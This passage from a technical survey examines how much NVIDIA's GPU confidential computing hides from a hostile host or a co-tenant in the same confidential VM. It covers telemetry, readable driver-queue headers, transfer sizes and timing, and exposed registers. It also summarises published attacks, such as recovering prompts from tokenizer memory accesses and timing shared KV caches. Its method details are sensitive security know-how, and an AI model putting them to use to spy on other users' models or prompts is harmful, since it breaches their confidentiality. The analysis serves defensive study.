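A spy in another CVM can't ask the driver for readings from a GPU that the host hasn't assigned to it, but the host may still have some of those readings. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list what the "health-only" information includes. It probably includes temperature, because an operator needs to know whether a GPU is overheating, and it may also include power. Even if these readings are anonymous, in that they don't name the customer, they could still change with the model's activity.

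The host can still read 1,042 register fields. Gu, Valdez and colleagues couldn't determine what they all mean, so it isn't clear whether any of them report power or clock speed.

Encryption doesn't hide how much power a model uses. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use was about the same with GPU-CC on, or slightly lower because the GPU spent more time waiting for data. The host's owner could also measure power use outside the GPU, although a reading for the whole server would combine several GPUs and the CPU.

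When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the Energon attack, NVIDIA advised operators to disable telemetry for confidential computing. The advice suggests that GPU-CC doesn't disable all telemetry automatically, and it leaves the decision to the operator, whom the customer doesn't trust. A host may therefore still be able to identify a model from power or temperature readings, though nobody appears to have tried this on a GPU in confidential mode.

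### Leftover data

GPU-CC erases the GPU's memory between customers so that one can't read what another left behind. The host can't skip this step. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, a security processor on the GPU deletes the encryption keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible outside the GPU. The processor can also erase individual pages when a program frees them.

The reset should protect against both types of leak described earlier, because the firmware erases the GPU's state as well as its memory. But the GPU doesn't reset between two programs in the same CVM. NVIDIA's newer descriptions of GPU-CC still don't specify whether it clears registers and local memory each time one kernel replaces another.

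### When users share one CVM

GPU-CC protects a CVM from the outside but doesn't protect the programs inside it from each other. A company might run several departments' models in one CVM, or a service might run its customers' code beside its own model. Gu, Valdez and colleagues note that most attacks on GPU hardware need the spy and victim to share a CVM, and that these attacks become a serious threat if an attacker breaks into it.

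This table compares a spy in the victim's CVM with one in a neighbouring CVM. The verdicts are inferences from what GPU-CC blocks and what the programs share, because nobody appears to have repeated these attacks in confidential mode.

| Channel | Spy in another CVM with its own GPU | Spy in the same CVM |
|---|---|---|
| GPU performance counters | Closed: GPU-CC disables them | Closed: GPU-CC disables them |
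| Free-memory queries | Closed by exclusive assignment | Open |
| Contention under time slicing | Closed by exclusive assignment | Open |
| Contention under MPS | Closed by exclusive assignment | Closed as long as GPU-CC doesn't support MPS |
| Leaks between MIG partitions | Don't arise without MIG support | Don't arise without MIG support |
| NVLink contention | Closed if one CVM has all the GPUs; untested on partitioned servers | Open if the CVM has linked GPUs |
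| NVLink counters | Not documented | Not documented |
| Host-memory contention | Untested | Untested |
| Power, temperature and clock readings | Closed to a neighbour using the driver; what the host can read is not documented | Probably open |
| Leftover data | Closed: the GPU erases it at every reset | Not documented for registers and local memory |

Counters are the clearest case of GPU-CC itself protecting users of the same CVM. The lack of MPS support also helps because programs have to take turns on the GPU. However, NVIDIA wrote in August 2025 that it might add MPS support in a future release.

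NVIDIA's list of functions unsupported in confidential mode doesn't include cudaMemGetInfo, which reports free GPU memory. On a B200, the driver reserves an extra 700 MB in this mode, but the amount is fixed, so it wouldn't hide the growth of a victim's KV cache.

GPU-CC makes timing attacks slightly harder. The function that Kim and colleagues used to read CUDA's timing events doesn't work reliably in confidential mode and can return negative times. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a deliberate defence against timing side channels, but NVIDIA lists the function as one it may enable later.

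A spy in the same CVM can still measure time without timing events. NVIDIA describes how FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, now uses the GPU's global timer instead. Song's spy used the same timer. A program can also measure time on the CPU, and Invalidate+Compare doesn't need a clock.

Users who don't trust each other therefore need separate CVMs. As long as GPU-CC doesn't support MIG or virtual GPUs, each CVM needs at least one GPU of its own.

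## What a malicious host still sees when confidential mode is on

GPU-CC stops a server's owner from reading a customer's data, but the owner still runs the host and can read any memory that the CVM shares with the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examines what a hostile host could learn from that memory about an H100 in confidential mode. A revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, was presented at MLSys 2026 and is the source of the register scan mentioned earlier.

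The attacker in the study controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and can also intercept PCI Express traffic. Like NVIDIA's white paper, the study excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks.

NVIDIA publishes the source code for only part of this system, the drivers that run in the CVM's operating system. The researchers modified these drivers to log what the CVM and GPU exchanged, and used the hypervisor to inspect the shared memory.

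### Why encryption leaves sizes and timing visible

The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through the staging buffer, which the host can also read. The CVM and GPU use 44 keys, 32 of which belong to the H100's eight copy engines. The sender changes a counter after each message, so sending the same prompt twice produces different encrypted data.

A malicious host can still see the size of each message. According to Asad and Grunseid, the transfers use AES-GCM, an encryption method whose output is as long as its input, apart from a short tag that reveals tampering. If a program sends 4,000 bytes, about 4,000 bytes appear in the buffer. The host can also see when data arrives there and in what order. Software could hide the sizes by padding every message to the same length, but this would use more bandwidth.

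Gu's team identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Requests to the GPU's management processor, and its replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and approximate lengths |
| Driver transfers | Small pieces of data for the same processor | Possibly whether a transfer is large or small, from its duration |
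| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each report |
| Unified memory | Commands that move pages and update address translations | The setup commands, with their queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory clearing | Commands to erase memory that a program has released | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers and kernel launches | Unknown, because NVIDIA keeps this code closed |

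### Driver commands with readable headers

The management processor, which NVIDIA calls the GPU System Processor (GSP), sets up the GPU and manages resources such as memory. The driver sends it commands through a queue in the staging buffer, encrypting the content of each command but leaving the header readable.

The host first has to find the queue. The driver keeps a table of 129 addresses in shared memory, and the first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore check each 4,096-byte page until it finds one that begins with its own address. For a CVM with 64 GiB of memory, this takes at most about 17 million comparisons. The other entries point to a command queue and a reply queue, each with 63 slots.

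A host that repeatedly checks the queue could count the driver's commands and record when each was sent. In a memory dump that Gu and colleagues showed at MLSys, one message header contained the sequence number 2,186 and a length of one slot. Gu and colleagues report that when a command fills several slots, the number of slots also identifies its type "with high accuracy", but they give no percentage. Presumably only a few of the 1,588 command types listed in NVIDIA's development kit need more than one slot.

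The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and positions as well as the contents.

These commands mostly manage the GPU rather than carry out the calculations in a model's layers, so the queue is probably busiest when a program starts, allocates memory or exits. That could still help an attacker, because the spy in *PAGE404* recognised language models partly from the burst of driver activity when they loaded. The spy had to infer that activity from delays, whereas a hostile host could log each command. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a log identifies a model.

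### The duration of small transfers

The driver and the GSP also exchange small pieces of data. The researchers recorded all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) during the life of one CVM. The transfers ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes.

Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times, because the command that started each transfer accounted for most of its duration. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A transfer's duration can therefore suggest whether it was large or small, but the researchers don't report how often such a guess would be wrong.

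They also appear to have measured the durations inside the CVM's own driver, which a hostile host can't modify. A real attacker would have to estimate them from when commands and replies appear in the queue, and those estimates might be less precise.

This path also carries far too little data to include a typical language model's weights. If all 4,394 transfers had been 4,096 bytes long, they would have moved 18 MB, while a model with eight billion two-byte weights takes up 16 GB. The copy engines move weights, prompts and answers, and the experiment didn't time those transfers.

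Gu and colleagues suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. Either would slow the driver but would probably have little effect on text generation, because this path mainly serves the driver.

### Faults, queue pointers and erased memory

A memory fault occurs when a program accesses memory that it isn't allowed to use or that isn't currently available. The GSP encrypts a report of each fault, puts it in the staging buffer and moves a pointer to show the driver where the newest report is. NVIDIA keeps this pointer in host-readable registers that normally belong to the access counters, so the host can learn when faults occur and roughly how many there are.

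The researchers consider this a low risk because faults are rare. Faults would be more common in a program that uses unified memory, where the pointer might reveal something about a model's layers. Page faults did so in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, though that attack also needed other readings.

The driver manages unified memory through 16 work queues, whose pointers are in the GPU's protected memory. It sets up these queues through another queue, whose pointers and completion signals are in the staging buffer, unencrypted and unsigned. A host could change these pointers to send the GPU to different commands, but it couldn't insert its own because the GPU would reject commands without a valid signature. In 2025 the researchers classed such tampering as denial of service, but in the revised version they say it partly undermines the integrity of the program's execution.

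When a program releases GPU memory, the driver sends the GPU's security processor commands to erase it. The driver signs these commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can read them. The security processor can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so the host can both read and alter its completion signals. For a large area of memory, the driver sends a series of commands and gets a signal after each one.

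The unencrypted commands may be more useful to a malicious host than the paper suggests. A command to erase memory has to specify which memory and how much, so the host could probably work out how much a program had released and when. This is similar to the free-memory readings described earlier, but covers only releases. As with those readings, PyTorch and vLLM would hide much of the activity, so the host might see little until the server shut down.

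The driver already has an encryption key for these commands but doesn't use it. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA may intend to encrypt them in a later version.

### The closed CUDA path

The CUDA path matters most to anyone who wants to spy on a neural network because it carries the weights, prompts and answers, as well as the code and settings for each kernel. The settings include the number of thread blocks, which can depend on the size of a layer.

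NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for this part of the driver. The researchers wrote a small CUDA program that allocated memory, copied data and launched a kernel. They replaced OpenSSL, the driver's encryption library, with a version that logged each operation. This showed that the driver used keys for the copy engines and the security processor, but not how it protected a kernel launch. The paper describes how NVIDIA could protect each type of data, but labels this as speculation.

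It is also unclear whether the host can count kernel launches. Asad and Grunseid write that every launch sends an encrypted command to the GSP. If this command went through the queue with readable headers, the host could see each launch. But in the logs from Gu's team, the CUDA part of the driver contacted the part that owns this queue mainly to start a program, set up channels and clean up memory. These logs are more direct evidence than Asad and Grunseid's description, so launches probably don't go through this queue. A researcher could check by watching the queue while a model generates text.

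### Which registers the host can still read

The register scan described earlier compared two H100s, only one of which was in confidential mode. It also separated the reads that returned zero from those that returned an error:

| Result of a read | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

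A read that returns zero gives the host less information than an error would, because the host can't tell whether the GPU is protecting a register at that address or nothing is there.

The number of visible fields doesn't show how much they leak, since one field that tracks the GPU's activity could reveal more about a model than any number of fields that never change. The paper doesn't report whether any of the values changed with the GPU's workload. Scanning the same GPU while it was idle and again while it ran a model would help answer this.

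Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but neither version of the paper includes a reply. In their MLSys slides, they conclude that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

### From encrypted traffic to a model or a prompt

None of these experiments identified a model, recovered a layer or estimated the length of a prompt. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so from encrypted traffic between a CVM and its GPU. Song and colleagues inferred answer lengths and refusals, but they used contention in host memory and didn't test CVMs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey, lists side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation among six open problems for confidential AI agents.

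By a rough calculation, loading the eight-billion-weight model would move 16 GB through the staging buffer, which could help the host narrow down a list of public models. If the server sent each prompt as four-byte token numbers, a 1,000-token prompt would add 4,000 bytes. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU also sends data back when the server chooses the next token. If it made one such transfer per token, a 500-token answer would produce 500 small transfers, which the host could count.

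This would be much harder on a busy server. If 64 requests ran together, one transfer could return a token for each, so a host counting transfers would learn only how long the whole group had been running. The server might also pad its transfers or combine several into one. The host would also need a reliable way to measure transfers on the CUDA path, which the IBM and Ohio State team couldn't inspect.

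The closest published attack by a malicious host uses the CPU's memory reads, not GPU traffic. A CVM normally splits a prompt into tokens on the CPU before sending anything to the GPU. This involves looking up pieces of text in a vocabulary, so the memory it reads depends on the prompt. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues spied on these reads in CVMs that use TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines.

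The host can't read the memory of a TDX confidential VM (CVM), but it can temporarily block access to chosen pages. When the CVM tries to use a blocked page, the processor stops the CVM and reports the page to the host. The host records the page, unblocks it and lets the CVM continue. To find which part of a page the CVM used, the host times its own attempts to read that memory. These reads don't return the real data, but the delay shows whether a particular 64-byte line is in the cache.

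Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts from a single recording, with an average similarity to the originals of 91.5 percent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. The test conditions reduced noise, because the processors ran at fixed speeds and each CVM had only one virtual processor. GPU-CC couldn't prevent this attack, because the leak occurs before the prompt reaches the GPU. The researchers also built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they describe its slowdown as acceptable.

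### What direct encrypted access would remove

With the TDISP and IDE standards, the GPU could access the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted link. The CVM would first check the GPU's identity and firmware, and the IOMMU would then let only that GPU access the memory.

Without a staging buffer, the driver could keep its queue headers, pointers and memory-clearing commands in private memory. Gu and colleagues add that programmers would no longer have to decide which data to encrypt, so they would be less likely to leave something exposed by mistake.

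The paper doesn't discuss what IDE would leave visible. Encryption doesn't hide how much data crosses a link or when, so an attacker with a probe on the link could probably still measure both. It is also unclear whether the host could read the fault pointer and the other exposed registers. Direct access wouldn't stop the attack on tokenization, because that attack doesn't depend on the staging buffer.

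Software support for direct access is incomplete. Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, Hopper and Blackwell support encrypted transfers only through staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for device authentication and encrypted PCI Express links, and its developers plan to extend that support.

### Leaks from the service itself

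GPU-CC also doesn't control how quickly a language-model service replies. Some services keep the KV cache of earlier prompts so that a new prompt with the same beginning needs less processing. If customers share this cache, one of them can guess at another's prompt, send the guess, and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. At 10,000 prompt tokens per second, a match of 1,000 tokens would save about a tenth of a second. *I Know What You Asked* (2025) and *InputSnatch* (2026), both cited in *PolicySniff*, describe attacks on shared caches.

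Someone who can see only a user's encrypted network traffic may also learn something about an answer. If a service sends each token separately without padding, the size of each message reveals the token's length. Padding hides the sizes but not the timing. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an attack that uses timing to learn about message content. The attack exploits methods such as speculative sampling, in which a model checks several guessed tokens at once, so predictable text arrives faster.
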